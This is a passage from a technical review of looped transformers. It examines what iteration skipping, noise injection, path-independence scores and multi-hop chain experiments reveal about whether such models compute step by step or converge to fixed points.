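The identity extends the conclusion to skips at or before iteration τ, because removing any k iterations still leaves at least τ, which is enough to reach h*. A harmless skip of iteration 2 therefore doesn't show that iteration 2 left the state unchanged.

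Real loops usually only come close to a fixed point. Suppose that every update after τ has size at most ε, and that G multiplies distances between nearby states by at most L. Skipping k iterations replaces h(T) with h(T−k), so the error is at most the sum of the last k updates:

‖h(T) − h(T−k)‖ ≤ ε (L^(T−k−τ) + … + L^(T−1−τ))

This bound is never more than kε, and it is much smaller if L is below 1 and the loop runs for many iterations after τ. In the halving loop x ← x/2 + 1, the update after iteration 5 has size 0.031, and skipping two of ten iterations changes the result by 0.0059, which equals the bound. Zhang and colleagues print the formula with every exponent one too high, which gives 0.0029, less than the actual change. Their conclusion still holds after the correction, since the error still shrinks in proportion to ε.

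### Sixty-four models that pass the same test

Zhang and colleagues also trained 64 small looped transformers to see whether these tests could distinguish good models from bad ones. Half were trained to report at every position whether the number of ones so far was odd, and the other half to add 1 to a binary number. The models also differed in input injection, position information, the rule for choosing the number of iterations, and the random seed. All 64 answered perfectly at the training lengths. On longer inputs, their scores ranged from 0 to 1, and scores for models that differed only in seed ranged from 0.10 to 0.95.

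Skipping one iteration did not reveal these differences. Fifty models solved at least eight of the test inputs of length 24, and with the iteration skipped, all fifty still solved every input they had solved before. The other 14 solved too few to be tested, so the result provides little information about the models that generalised worst.

Measures of similarity between successive iterations were no better at predicting performance on longer inputs. Jacobian alignment ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 and attention-pattern similarity from 0.76 to 0.99, but no measure had a rank correlation with performance stronger than 0.32. With 32 models per task, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, though a weak real relationship could also go undetected. On solved inputs, every model's updates stayed below 1% of the state's size in the last third of the loop, so the proposition offers a natural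 explanation for these results. Zhang and colleagues note that the tests can be informative in loops that don't settle.

### Skipping several iterations in a row

Zhang and colleagues also skipped one, two or four consecutive iterations, starting at every possible point. Some of their models solve a sequence from left to right, finishing a few more positions at each iteration. These models kept all their answers only when the skip began after the last position was finished. In models that seemed to refine the whole answer at once, the starting point made no difference.

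The result for the left-to-right models is puzzling, because both the identity and the paper's own definition of a skip imply that the starting point should never matter. The way the cases were grouped could explain the pattern. Suppose a loop runs for ten iterations, and one input is finished after four and another after nine. Skipping two iterations leaves eight, so the first input still reaches its answer and the second does not, wherever the skip begins. But only the first input has two iterations left to skip after it is finished. The "after" group then contains only successes, while the "before" group contains both successes and failures, even though the starting point affects neither input.

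The test can measure how many iterations can be skipped before the loop's answer changes. That number gives the iteration at which the answer settled. Zhang and colleagues prefer to measure this iteration directly and compare it across input lengths.

### Skipping tokens that have settled

Engineers skip iterations to reduce the compute that looped models need. They usually do it token by token, since some tokens' states stop changing much earlier than others. *FlashLoop* (Yang and Liu, 2026) updates only the tokens whose states changed most in the previous iteration and reuses the old states, keys and values for the rest. Combined with a compressed cache and attention that takes less compute, this made Ouro-1.4B 1.59 times as fast, while its GSM8K score rose from 78.8% to 79.6%. Huginn became 1.52 times as fast, and its score fell from 27.5% to 25.7%.

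*SwiftLoop* (Zhao, Wan and Chen, 2026) trains a small predictor to decide when to freeze each token. Its inputs are the token's current state and latest update, and it is trained on complete runs, where the later iterations are known. One version predicts how much the token's keys and values will still change. Another predicts how much freezing the token would change the relative probabilities of the model's two most likely outputs. The table shows the version that worked better for each model, with iteration counts averaged over the prompt's tokens.

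| Model | Test | Iterations used | Accuracy with all iterations | Accuracy with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | ARC-Challenge | 2.2 of 4 | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B | HellaSwag | 2.0 of 4 | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Ouro-1.4B | WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 2.1 of 4 | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| Huginn | ARC-Challenge | 14.1 of 32 | 44.4% | 44.2% |
| Huginn | HellaSwag | 12.4 of 32 | 68.0% | 67.8% |
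| Huginn | WinoGrande | 14.0 of 32 | 63.2% | 63.1% |

The model can therefore skip roughly half of the iterations on the prompt with almost no loss of accuracy. In Ouro, Zhao and colleagues allowed tokens to freeze only after the second iteration, and on HellaSwag nearly every prompt token froze at that point. But these are multiple-choice tests, and skipping iterations may reduce accuracy more on problems that need several steps of arithmetic.

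Huang and colleagues found such a difference in their 1.6-billion-parameter model, which was trained with a varying number of iterations that averaged five. They reduced the number of iterations equally for all prompt tokens but kept five for each answer token.

| Iterations on the prompt | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven short-answer tests | 60.0% | 58.4% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
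| GSM8K | 47.9% | 44.3% | 33.1% | 6.2% |

Reducing the iterations from five to two lowered scores by 5 points on the short-answer tests and by almost 15 on GSM8K. This model had been trained to approach fixed points, but it may not have been close to one after two or three iterations. In its 100-million-parameter counterpart, the median token did not settle until iteration 7.

A lower average number of iterations doesn't save a proportional amount of time either, because models often process many texts together and the whole batch has to wait for the token that needs the most iterations. In the 370-million-parameter model of Wu and colleagues, the average token took 2.8 iterations, but a batch of 32 texts needed 4.4.

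### Harmless skips and reasoning steps

Zhao and colleagues also tested LOTUS, a looped model that works on a word problem in 150 hidden positions, or slots, before it writes the answer. It updates all the slots in six iterations, and its training tied the slots to the steps of written solutions. Halving the iterations for every slot lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 2.7 points in a version with one billion parameters, but by 30.9 and 15.6 points in two versions with three billion. With selective freezing, the smaller model used an average of 1.8 iterations per slot and lost half a point, while the larger ones needed about five to keep their accuracy.

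In all three versions, the average number of iterations rose with the number of steps in the reference solution. This fits the step hypothesis, although a loop could also converge more slowly on harder problems. Because LOTUS learned from written steps, Huginn and Ouro may not behave the same way.

The experiments on LOTUS also show that freezing a slot can be harmless even if it has not settled. Among slots that went on to drift substantially, 63% could be frozen with less than a 1% change in the model's preference between its top two outputs. A small update is weak evidence that a slot has settled, since 58% of slots whose keys and values had barely changed in the latest iteration later drifted past the researchers' tolerance.

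If skipping k iterations at every position doesn't change the answer, this shows only that the model could reach the same answer in T − k iterations. That rules out a procedure that needs all T iterations on that input, but the walk and the halving loop both pass this test with ten iterations. A harmful skip doesn't distinguish them either, because a loop that approaches a fixed point can also give a wrong answer if it stops too soon. Freezing a single position is more informative because the other positions keep running, so the result can show whether they depend on later updates to that position.

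## Adding noise to the loop's starting state

Adding noise changes the contents of the hidden state, whereas skipping or freezing an iteration only removes an update. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise before the first iteration. Re-read loops answered about as well as before even when the noise was fifty times the size of the state, while carry loops lost the prompt when it was four times the size. Most of this difference comes from where each design keeps the prompt, so the experiment is weaker evidence about steps and convergence than it appears.

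### The experiment on eight models

Olszowiec and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of seven sets, which included trivia, exam questions, creative requests and requests that a model should refuse. For each prompt, a model wrote one clean answer and three noisy answers at every noise level. If u is the starting state and η is a random vector of the same shape, the noisy start is

ũ = u + α ‖u‖ η / ‖η‖

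so at α = 4 the noise is four times as large as the state. The carry loops received noise from α = 0.25 upward, and the re-read loops only from α = 4 to α = 50.

The paper's main text describes adding noise only at the last prompt position, but the formula in its appendix adds noise at all prompt positions. The results fit the formula better. Noise at one position would leave the rest of the prompt readable through attention, and it could not easily make a model mistake one word of a request for another, as happened at moderate noise levels.

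An answer counts as broken if, for example, more than half of its five-word sequences are repeats. It counts as on topic if at least 15% of the request's content words appear near its beginning, and as a refusal if it contains one of 25 stock phrases early on. These simple rules can misclassify a single answer, but they are unlikely to miss a collapse. The table shows the percentage of answers to the safety prompts that were fluent and on topic.

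| Model | Loop | No noise | α = 0.5 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 12 | α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | carry | 75 | 75 | 51 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Ouro-2.6B | carry | 79 | 78 | 70 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Huginn | re-read | 63 | – | – | 54 | 53 | 63 |
| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 44 | – | – | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Parcae-1.3B | re-read | 35 | – | – | 34 | 35 | 29 |

The Ouro models maintain their performance until the noise is as large as the state, and LoopUS does so until the noise is half as large. Huginn's dip at α = 4 and α = 12 is odd, because noise that hurts performance at four times the state's size should hurt it at least as much at fifty times. Some other difference between the runs is a more likely cause of the dip than the noise.

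Even where these rates stay steady, the wording of the answers changes. On a similarity scale where 1 means an identical answer, Ouro-1.4B scores 0.48 at α = 1, and Huginn scores between 0.62 and 0.66 at every noise level. In Ouro, most of this divergence builds up across tokens rather than across iterations. At α = 0.25, the noisy and clean runs agree on the first token for 92% to 98% of prompts, but after 100 tokens they agree at only 26% to 48% of positions.

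### Refusals at twice the state's size

At α = 2, the Ouro models still write mostly fluent text but often misread the request, while most of LoopUS's answers are already broken.

Ouro-1.4B refused 73% of the safety requests without noise and 25% at α = 2, but few of the lost refusals turned into harmful help. Some became broken text, which rose from 2% to 29% of answers. Olszowiec and colleagues read the 73 answers that stayed on topic without refusing. Only 12 of them, or 4% of the 300 safety answers in this check, did what the harmful request asked. Another 24 answered a harmless request that the model had misread or invented, and 25 began to reason about the request without reaching an answer within the 128-token limit.

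The larger Ouro lost far fewer refusals, with its refusal rate falling from 66% to 57%. The Thinking models refused more often with noise, because they dropped their usual reasoning and opened with a short refusal. Noise at this level therefore makes behaviour unreliable without consistently raising or lowering refusal rates. Among the re-read loops, only Huginn refuses often enough without noise to show an effect on refusals, since the other two refuse about 1% of requests. In the runs at α = 33 and α = 50, Huginn lost 14 of the 90 refusals it gave without noise and gained 15 new ones.

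### Settling without the prompt

At α = 4 and above, the carry loops produce either broken text or fluent text about something else, such as mathematics or Python code. Olszowiec and colleagues call this "prompt amnesia": the model can still produce language but no longer retains the question.

Ouro becomes more confident in this condition. The average probability of its top token rises from about 0.8 to about 0.9, and the top token stops changing earlier than in a clean run. A monitor that looked for low confidence or late changes in the top token would miss the failure. The result also weakens any argument that an answer is good because the loop settled on it early, since a loop can settle immediately and with high confidence on a token unrelated to the prompt.

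The difference between settling and recovering is even clearer in LoopUS, which runs for up to 20 iterations and so has more time than Ouro to repair damage. At α = 2 and α = 4, its updates still shrink much as they do in a clean run, but between 71% and 89% of its answers are broken because the loop settles in the wrong place. In a carry loop, the starting state determines where the loop settles, so adding noise to that state can change where it ends up.

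### Why the two designs do not face the same test

In a carry loop, u is the embedded prompt or a state computed from it. Noise in the starting state damages the loop's only copy of this information, so later iterations have no clean copy from which to correct the error. Adding noise to an ordinary transformer's embedded prompt would cause the same problem.

In a re-read loop, the starting state u is already random, so adding noise just gives the loop a different random vector to start from. That vector is unusual only in its length, which is 4 to 50 times the normal length. The embedded prompt e stays intact.

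For Huginn, even the length of the starting state hardly matters. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) reports that the length of Huginn's state stays almost constant, at 76.4, over all 32 iterations. The first update is nearly as long as the state and mostly removes the starting noise. Because the block rescales its own output, a starting state fifty times too long has the normal length after the first iteration.

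The halving loop x ← x/2 + e shows both cases. If noise moves x by 50 at the start, the error is 0.2 after 8 iterations and 0.0008 after 16. If the noise instead moves e from 1 to 5, and the loop has no other record of e, x converges to 10 instead of 2. The first case may also explain a small difference among the re-read loops. Parcae ran for 8 iterations, and the similarity of its answers to the clean ones fell from 0.53 at α = 4 to 0.39 at α = 50. Huginn and Rec-OLMo ran for 16, and their similarity fell by no more than 0.02. These figures are consistent with a modest effect of the number of iterations, although Olszowiec and colleagues judge Parcae as robust as the others and conclude that the number of iterations doesn't predict robustness.

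A fairer comparison would damage e, the injected prompt, in the loops that re-read it. The closest test is the earlier experiment, where weakening the injected prompt changed Huginn's next token for all eight prompts. Huginn's output is far less sensitive to a bad starting state than to a bad prompt.

Olszowiec and colleagues also measured the distance between the noisy and clean states through the loop. They conclude that re-read loops behave "exactly like fixed-point solvers", but their measurements don't clearly support this. In Huginn, the distance after the last iteration was still 93% to 97% of the distance after the first, and in Parcae it was 97% to 98%. If the loop were pulling both runs towards the same fixed point, nearly all of that distance should have disappeared. It probably remained because they averaged over the tokens of the answer, where the two runs had often written different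 words. Different words have different fixed points, so this measurement can't show how well the loop removes noise.

### Path independence and how to score it

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) proposes that some looped networks solve harder problems when they run for longer because they are path independent, meaning that they tend to end up in the same behaviour wherever they start. The halving loop is path independent, but the rule x ← x + 1 is not, because its result depends on the starting value and the number of iterations. The final behaviour can be a fixed point or a cycle, as long as the loop always reaches the same one.

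Their test is harsher than random noise, because it starts the loop from a state that is a finished result for another input. For two inputs, it works as follows:

1. Run each input from the normal start to its final state. Call these states z₁ and z₂.
2. Run input 1 again, starting from z₂, and input 2 again, starting from z₁. Call the new final states z₁′ and z₂′.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between z₁ and z₁′ and between z₂ and z₂′, and take the average.

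Anil and colleagues call this measure the asymptotic alignment score. A score of 1 means that the foreign state had no lasting effect on the loop. They checked the score by searching for starting states that would lead a network to a different result. On mazes, this attack reduced the accuracy of a network with a score of 0.32 from 87% to zero, while a network with a score of 1.00 stayed at 100%.

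They trained small convolutional networks, which process their input through local filters, on two tasks. One was solving 9×9 mazes, and the other was reporting, at each position in a 32-bit string, whether the number of ones so far was odd. They then tested the networks on larger mazes and on strings of other lengths. Networks with high scores solved the harder problems and improved with more iterations, while networks with low scores got worse beyond their trained depth. On 64-bit strings, for example, a network with a score of 0.99 was 100% accurate and one with a score of 0.62 was 67% accurate.

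A third factor could explain this correlation, so Anil and colleagues also changed how they trained 12 networks for the bit-string task. Starting half of the examples from random noise, or varying the number of iterations, raised both the path-independence score and the accuracy. Penalising networks for reaching the same state from different starts lowered both. This is good evidence that path independence helps on such puzzles, although each change to training may also have affected something else. In the small transformers of Zhang and colleagues, however, path-independence scores did not predict which models would generalise.

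Path independence also doesn't count against step-by-step computation. Suppose each position in the bit-string task repeatedly combines its own bit with the current answer of its left neighbour. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the right answers are 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means odd. From the wrong starting state 0, 0, 1, 1, the loop gives:

| Iteration | State | Correct from the left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
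| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 4 |

The procedure reaches the same answer from any other starting state within four iterations. It has a single fixed point and would get a perfect score, but it takes one step per iteration and can need all four. We therefore can't tell from Huginn's tolerance of noise whether its loop works like this procedure or like the halving loop.

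Geiping and colleagues call Huginn path independent because its states showed similar orbits and drifts from different random starts, but they did not compute the score. In a test similar to the score's second step, they started each new token's loop from the previous token's final state, which helped the loop converge in one or two fewer iterations.

Random starting states are not essential to a good re-read loop either. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compared a model that started from noise with a matched one that started from the embedded prompt. The model that started from noise scored 3.3 points higher on ARC-Challenge and 1.2 points higher on GSM8K, but the other model did better on six of the ten benchmarks. The comparison did not test path independence or depths beyond those used in training.

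### Noise in the middle of the loop

Adding noise partway through the loop is a better test than adding it to the starting state, because the later state contains computed results that the noise can destroy. In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) added noise of 10% of the state's size at an intermediate iteration and measured how the resulting difference grew or shrank.

| Model | Design | Change in the difference per iteration or layer |
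|---|---|---|
| Huginn | looped, 32 iterations | × 0.892 |
| Sona | looped, 8 block applications | × 1.067 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | ordinary, 28 layers | × 1.011 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ordinary, 28 layers | × 1.060 |

At Huginn's rate, the difference halves about every six iterations and falls to about a sixth after 16. This recovery is slow enough that noise added near the end of a normal run would still be present when the state reaches the coda. Sona, a looped model with 543 million parameters that Dau and colleagues trained, amplifies noise much as the ordinary transformers do.

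Dau and colleagues tested whether Sona differed from Huginn because it had been trained at one fixed depth. They trained two copies of Sona for another 1,000 steps, one at varying depths and one at the fixed depth. The rates were 1.053 and 1.069 respectively, so varying the depth barely lowered the rate, at least in such a short run. They conclude that Huginn has learned a contraction, a map that brings any two states closer together. Random noise can't establish this, because in a space of 5,280 dimensions it puts very little weight on any single direction. The loop could preserve or amplify the noise in a few important directions while the total size of the noise shrank.

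These measurements concern the state and not the answer. Geiping, Yang and Su (2025), in *Efficient Parallel Samplers for Recurrent-Depth Models*, supply some evidence about answers. Their method speeds up Huginn by working on many tokens at once, with a few iterations on each before it drafts the next token. Before each round of iterations, it can mix noise into the unfinished states:

z′ = (1 − β) z + β · noise

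The share of noise, β, falls as a token gets closer to completion. With two iterations per round and β set to 0.5, Huginn solved 40.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 41.8% when it ran normally. Its score fell further on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, from 31.6% to 27.8%. Some of these losses may come from the faster method rather than the noise.

Moderate noise improved the trade-off between speed and accuracy when the model ran few iterations per round, although Huginn's training added no noise to its intermediate states. With four iterations per round, noise no longer helped. The noise fades, so the last iterations can repair the state. The result therefore fits the slow recovery that Dau and colleagues measured.

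Compressing a model also disturbs its loop, since rounding the weights introduces an error at every iteration. According to *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026), Huginn solves 42% of GSM8K problems at full precision and 3% with its weights rounded to 3 bits. If the last sixteen iterations use the precise weights, the score returns to 40%. The earlier errors therefore do almost no lasting harm, but this may be because the precise iterations start again without using the state the rounded ones produced. Geiping, Yang and Su found that Huginn solves 31.6% of these problems with only eight iterations from a random start, so sixteen could account for most of the 40% on their own.

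For Ouro, the closest evidence also comes from compression. *LoopQuant* (2026) rounded the weights and intermediate values of the Thinking models to 4 bits and compared their hidden states with those of the full-precision models on GSM8K. With standard rounding methods, the error grew as the loop went on. But every layer adds new rounding error, so the total could grow even if Ouro partly corrected earlier errors. Adding a single disturbance between two iterations would test whether Ouro corrects errors, and in the concept-swapping trials it sometimes did undo such a disturbance.

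## Multi-hop questions and the number of iterations they need

A model asked to name the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* has to find John Lennon before it can look up Yoko Ono. Each of these lookups is a hop. Researchers can build questions with a known number of hops, vary the number of iterations, and measure the longest chain a looped model can follow. More iterations generally allow longer chains, but the gain is often two or three hops per iteration rather than one. A loop that converges can also produce a similar curve of chain length against iterations.

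### Combining two facts from the weights

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers from scratch on invented facts, each linking two entities by a relation. A question gives the first entity and a list of relations, and the model must name the entity at the end of the chain. The prompt doesn't contain the facts, so the model has to store them in its weights, and it can't write down the intermediate entities. The looped block has four layers, with no prelude or coda, and receives the question only once. The training loss covered only the answer after the last iteration, so the earlier iterations, unlike Ouro's, didn't have to produce a usable prediction.

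The first test was whether a model could combine facts it had never seen combined. The training data contained 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-hop questions, but 5% of the facts appeared in none of those questions. The test used nearly 2,000 two-hop questions built only from these held-out facts. An ordinary four-layer transformer failed completely, and so did an eight-layer one, which does as much computation as two iterations of the loop. Models trained with two or more iterations learned to answer the questions, but only long after they had memorised the training set. This took about 2,000 passes through the data with four iterations and about 7,000 with two.

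An ordinary transformer looks up the second fact in its later layers. If a fact only appears alone in training, the model may store it in early layers, where the second hop can't use it. A looped model applies the same layers again, so a fact stored anywhere in the block is available in the next iteration. If the looped models had performed both hops within one iteration, they should have failed like the ordinary four-layer model, so on these questions the second hop probably happens in a later iteration than the first.

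### Restoring and changing the intermediate entity

Kohli and colleagues checked this with activation patching. A two-hop question has three tokens, one for the first entity and one for each of the two relations. They corrupted the first entity and the first relation, which damages the first hop. Then, after one chosen layer, they restored the hidden state from the clean run only at the first relation's position and measured how far the correct answer recovered. They repeated this for each layer of the unrolled loop.

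Restoring the state after any layer of the first iteration helped recover the answer, so the rest of the run uses what this position holds during iteration 1. The logit lens decodes the intermediate entity at the same position, which suggests that the later iteration uses this entity. In the ordinary eight-layer transformer, the intermediate entity became readable at about layer 5 for familiar combinations but only at layer 7 or later for unfamiliar ones, which left almost no layers for the second hop.

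The patch doesn't show exactly when the first hop happens. After the first layer, the restored state may hold only the first entity and the relation, and later layers could still combine them to complete the lookup. A question with only two hops also can't establish a general rate of hops per iteration.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, intervened between the two iterations of a similar model. Their test was stricter, because it used a separate set of 500 entities that never appeared in any two-hop training question. After iteration 1, the logit lens gave the correct intermediate entity a probability of almost exactly 1, but the model answered only 8.3% of the questions. They then replaced the state h at that position with a mixture,

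h′ = (1 − α) h + α e

where e is the normalised embedding of the entity that h decodes to. With α = 0.1, accuracy rose to 25.9%, and with α of about 0.5 it approached 100%, without any retraining. The second iteration could perform the second hop once it received the entity in roughly the form it has in a prompt. Perfect decoding had not guaranteed that the next iteration could use the result.

This model does perform one hop per iteration. After iteration 1 it recalled every fact but answered only 8.8% of the two-hop questions from its own training set, compared with 100% after iteration 2. But Fu and colleagues set the number of iterations to match the number of hops, so the experiment can't show how many hops per iteration a model would perform if it had more iterations than hops.

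Ouro shows a similar division of work when the facts are in the prompt. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* tested two Ouro models on scenes with four people, four boxes and four colours. When asked for the colour in a person's box, Ouro-1.4B ranked the right colour first in 58.3% of cases after one iteration and 93.8% after three. The larger model improved from 65.3% to 99.5%. Both models answered at least 95% of the corresponding one-hop questions correctly after a single iteration.

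The experiment then moved attention queries, the vectors that help determine what an attention head attends to, from iteration 3 into iteration 1. It moved only the queries at the last position of the prompt, and kept each in its own layer and head. This corrected 90% of the questions that the smaller model got wrong at iteration 1 and right at iteration 3, and 97% of such questions for the larger model. Queries from a different question corrected 24% and 21%, about the chance rate of 25%. So iteration 1 could already retrieve the colour when given the right queries. But those queries came from iteration 3, so the result doesn't show that both hops fit into one iteration.

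In another version, the donor and the receiver asked about the same person, who had a different box in each prompt. The most common answer, in 45% and 48% of cases, was the colour that the receiver's prompt gave for the donor's box, while the donor's answer appeared in 13% and 8%. So the queries carried information about the box more often than they carried the finished answer. However, about a third of the larger model's answers instead followed the position of the line that had held the donor's answer.

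### Chains of up to 24 hops

For longer chains, Kohli and colleagues used 200 entities and 10 relations. Training started with two-hop questions and added one hop each time the model reached 95% accuracy on unseen questions of the current length. A model trained with six iterations learned chains of up to 13 hops, and models trained with seven and eight iterations both learned chains of up to 16. This is about two hops per iteration, similar to the two or three hops that an ordinary four-layer transformer learned. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned longer chains than the four-layer one, but shorter chains than looped models with the same number of layer applications.

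No model did well on chains longer than those in training when run for its trained number of iterations. With extra iterations, the model trained with six iterations reached 17 hops, and the model trained with eight reached 24. Models trained with four or fewer did not benefit from extra iterations. The ordinary transformers, with 8, 16 and 24 layers, could not answer chains longer than those they had learned.

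Part of the difference between 17 and 24 hops comes from the training data, because the eight-iteration model was also trained on longer chains. When every model was trained on chains of up to 12 hops, the six-iteration model reached 14 hops and the eight-iteration model reached 19. A model trained with a random number of iterations between two and eight also reached 19. Its advantage was that it learned longer chains when allowed to continue.

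The speed of learning suggests that the models reuse one rule. The model with varying iterations needed over 1.3 million training updates to master four hops, but few more to reach 19. A version that had learned 20 hops was then trained only on 21-hop questions, and it passed 90% accuracy after as few as 50 updates. A model that learned a separate procedure for each length should have needed far more.

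In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained on up to 40 hops did well even at 80, so they seemed able to perform several hops in a single layer. To check, Kohli and colleagues took a 60-hop question and replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from another 60-hop question, covering every position and every layer of every iteration. Replacements at the last few relations affected the answer most. If the model had followed the whole chain, changing the early part should have mattered too.

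The model had learned a shortcut, because in that data the last few relations almost determined the answer. If several people have the same employer, for instance, chains that start from different people can merge. The researchers therefore made every relation a permutation, so no two entities share a target and chains with different starting points never merge. All the results up to 24 hops come from this corrected data. Without the patching, the accuracy curve would have suggested that the loop performs many hops per iteration.

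### Where extra iterations stop helping

The models still could not solve very long chains because they overthink. Kohli and colleagues measured how far the correct entity's score was ahead of the highest-scoring alternative. In every model, this lead grew for some iterations and then shrank. Its peak was lower on longer chains, so a smaller decline was enough to lose the correct answer. For the model trained with varying numbers of iterations, running more than 15 iterations did not further improve results on longer chains.

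Varying the number of iterations during training made the decline much slower. Supplying the question again at every iteration did not solve the problem, which agrees with the results of Zhou and colleagues on symbol sequences. The starting weights also mattered. The main experiments used a block that initially left its input unchanged. When the same five-iteration model was trained five times from ordinary random weights, two runs kept their accuracy as the loop continued and three lost some of it. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about how a design affects overthinking.

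Stopping the loop at the right time is also difficult. Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn once its predicted probabilities barely changed between iterations. In these models, that rule often stopped the loop too soon, while the probabilities were still spread over many entities. Also requiring a confident prediction gave better results and made the number of iterations follow the number of hops more closely. The output can therefore stay nearly constant for an iteration or more before the model has found the answer.

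### Liar chains and object swaps

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, ran similar tests on a model built from Ouro-1.4B. They froze Ouro's weights and trained 61 million additional parameters, mostly small corrections to its weight matrices. SanSi outputs a probability for every answer option after each of its eight iterations, rather than generating text, and training scored all eight sets of probabilities.

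In a liar chain, each person says that another tells the truth or lies, and the model must decide whether the last person is truthful. In an object swap, five people exchange objects, and the model must say who ends up with one of them. The chain length is the number of relevant statements or swaps, and each question includes an equal number of irrelevant ones. Training used lengths 1 to 8, and testing used lengths 1 to 16, with 120 questions per length. In the table, a model handles a length if it scores at least 75% at that length and all shorter ones.

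| Iterations | Liar chains: longest handled | Accuracy, lengths 1–8 | Accuracy, lengths 9–16 | Object swaps: longest handled | Accuracy, lengths 1–8 | Accuracy, lengths 9–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 69.0% | 49.9% | 2 | 57.8% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 88.0% | 51.6% | 3 | 74.2% | 40.1% |
| 4 | 11 | 96.6% | 70.9% | 7 | 86.8% | 57.3% |
| 8 | 11 | 97.0% | 72.6% | 9 | 88.2% | 63.7% |
| 16 | 11 | 96.9% | 72.7% | 7 | 87.6% | 64.0% |

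Guessing scores 50% on liar chains and 20% on object swaps. Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model with three times as many parameters and the same training, handled both tasks only up to length 3 and was at chance on liar chains longer than 8. Training it four times as long raised its limit on liar chains to 5 but left it near chance on the longer ones.

With each added iteration, SanSi handles close to three more statements on liar chains, up to the fourth iteration, and fewer than two more swaps on the swap task. The 75% threshold exaggerates small differences. With eight iterations, SanSi narrowly missed it on ten swaps, scoring 74.7%, and average accuracy stayed almost the same despite the apparent drop from 9 to 7 swaps at 16 iterations.

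Each iteration of SanSi has 24 layers, enough for several lookups, which helps explain why it doesn't move one statement at a time. The training objective also rewards finishing in fewer iterations. On a chain of eight statements, a model that resolved one per iteration would have to guess at seven of the eight readings, and the objective penalises each wrong guess.

Answers also settle too early for the model to be processing one statement per iteration. On liar chains, the answer stopped changing after an average of 1.0 iterations for length 1, 2.3 for length 8 and 4.2 for length 16. With only two options, many early guesses match the final answer by chance, which lowers these averages. But at length 8, the answers after one and eight iterations differed in 52% of cases, and those cases settled after at most 3.5 iterations on average, well below the eight that one statement per iteration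 would require. This limit assumes that all the other answers settled at iteration 1.

A shortage of iterations can't explain SanSi's errors on the longest chains. At three statements per iteration, six iterations would be enough for length 16, but accuracy there was only 60.3% after eight. Doubling the iterations to 16 hardly changed the average accuracy for lengths 9 to 16. SanSi may have learned to stop working on a chain after about as many statements as it saw in training, or its intermediate results may become unreliable. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

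### Could convergence produce the same curves?

A loop that converges more slowly on longer chains would also need more iterations to answer them. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse an example exactly, using a simplified one-layer model that decides which vertices of a graph are connected. The model's starting state is a matrix P that mixes each vertex's value with those of its neighbours. In a path, an interior vertex keeps half its own value and adds a quarter of each neighbour's. Repeatedly multiplying by P evens out the values among connected vertices and keeps unconnected ones separate.

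Each iteration cubes this matrix, so t iterations amount to 3^t multiplications. In a path of four vertices, three iterations (27 multiplications) reduce the slowest-fading difference to 1.4% of its original size. In a path of 16 vertices, three iterations leave 77% of it, while six iterations (729 multiplications) leave less than 0.1%. Consistent with this, a model trained with three iterations on four-vertex paths found every connection in 16-vertex paths at six iterations. It missed connections when run for too few iterations and reported false ones when run for too many.

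The false connections come from a small bias that training introduces. If N is the number of vertices and E is the matrix with 1/N in every entry, the state after t iterations is

H(t) = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) (P^(3^t) − E)

With γ = 1, the loop converges to the right answer. Training at a fixed number of iterations usually gives a γ slightly below 1, because this reduces the error remaining after that many iterations. The second term then fades, and the model overthinks because the state approaches E, a fixed point that is the same for every graph and contains no information about the question. Something similar might happen in the models of Kohli and colleagues, where the right answer's lead also rises and then falls.

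The tripling doesn't match the language-like tasks, where reach grew roughly in proportion to the number of iterations until it levelled off. But other convergent loops spread information more slowly, so this mismatch doesn't rule out convergence in general.

Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*, provide a case where extra iterations extend a model's reach although they don't continue the computation any further. They looped the middle layers G of existing models with the update

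h(k+1) = h(k) + (1/K) (G(h(k)) − h(k))

for K iterations. With one iteration, the state moves all the way to G's output. With four, it moves a quarter of the way each time and recalculates the direction in between. A larger K follows the same path in smaller moves, much as a curve drawn with more line segments is smoother but no longer.

Von, a 395-million-parameter model, was tested on stories in which it had to combine statements about the positions of objects. A version trained without a loop could combine about 6.4 statements before its accuracy fell halfway to chance. The looped version reached 9.6 with four iterations, although no training story had more than five statements. In a test on a single training run, random noise added between iterations mostly persisted to the end, and large disturbances grew, so the iterations were not converging to a fixed point.

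Liar chains rule out the simplest fixed-point account, in which the first iteration gives a rough answer and later ones refine it. Reversing any one relevant statement reverses the correct answer, so a model that has missed one can only guess. On lengths 9 to 16, SanSi was near chance after two iterations and scored 70.9% after four, so it must have taken in more of the chain during the third and fourth iterations. If the loop is converging, it must pass information along the chain as it converges.

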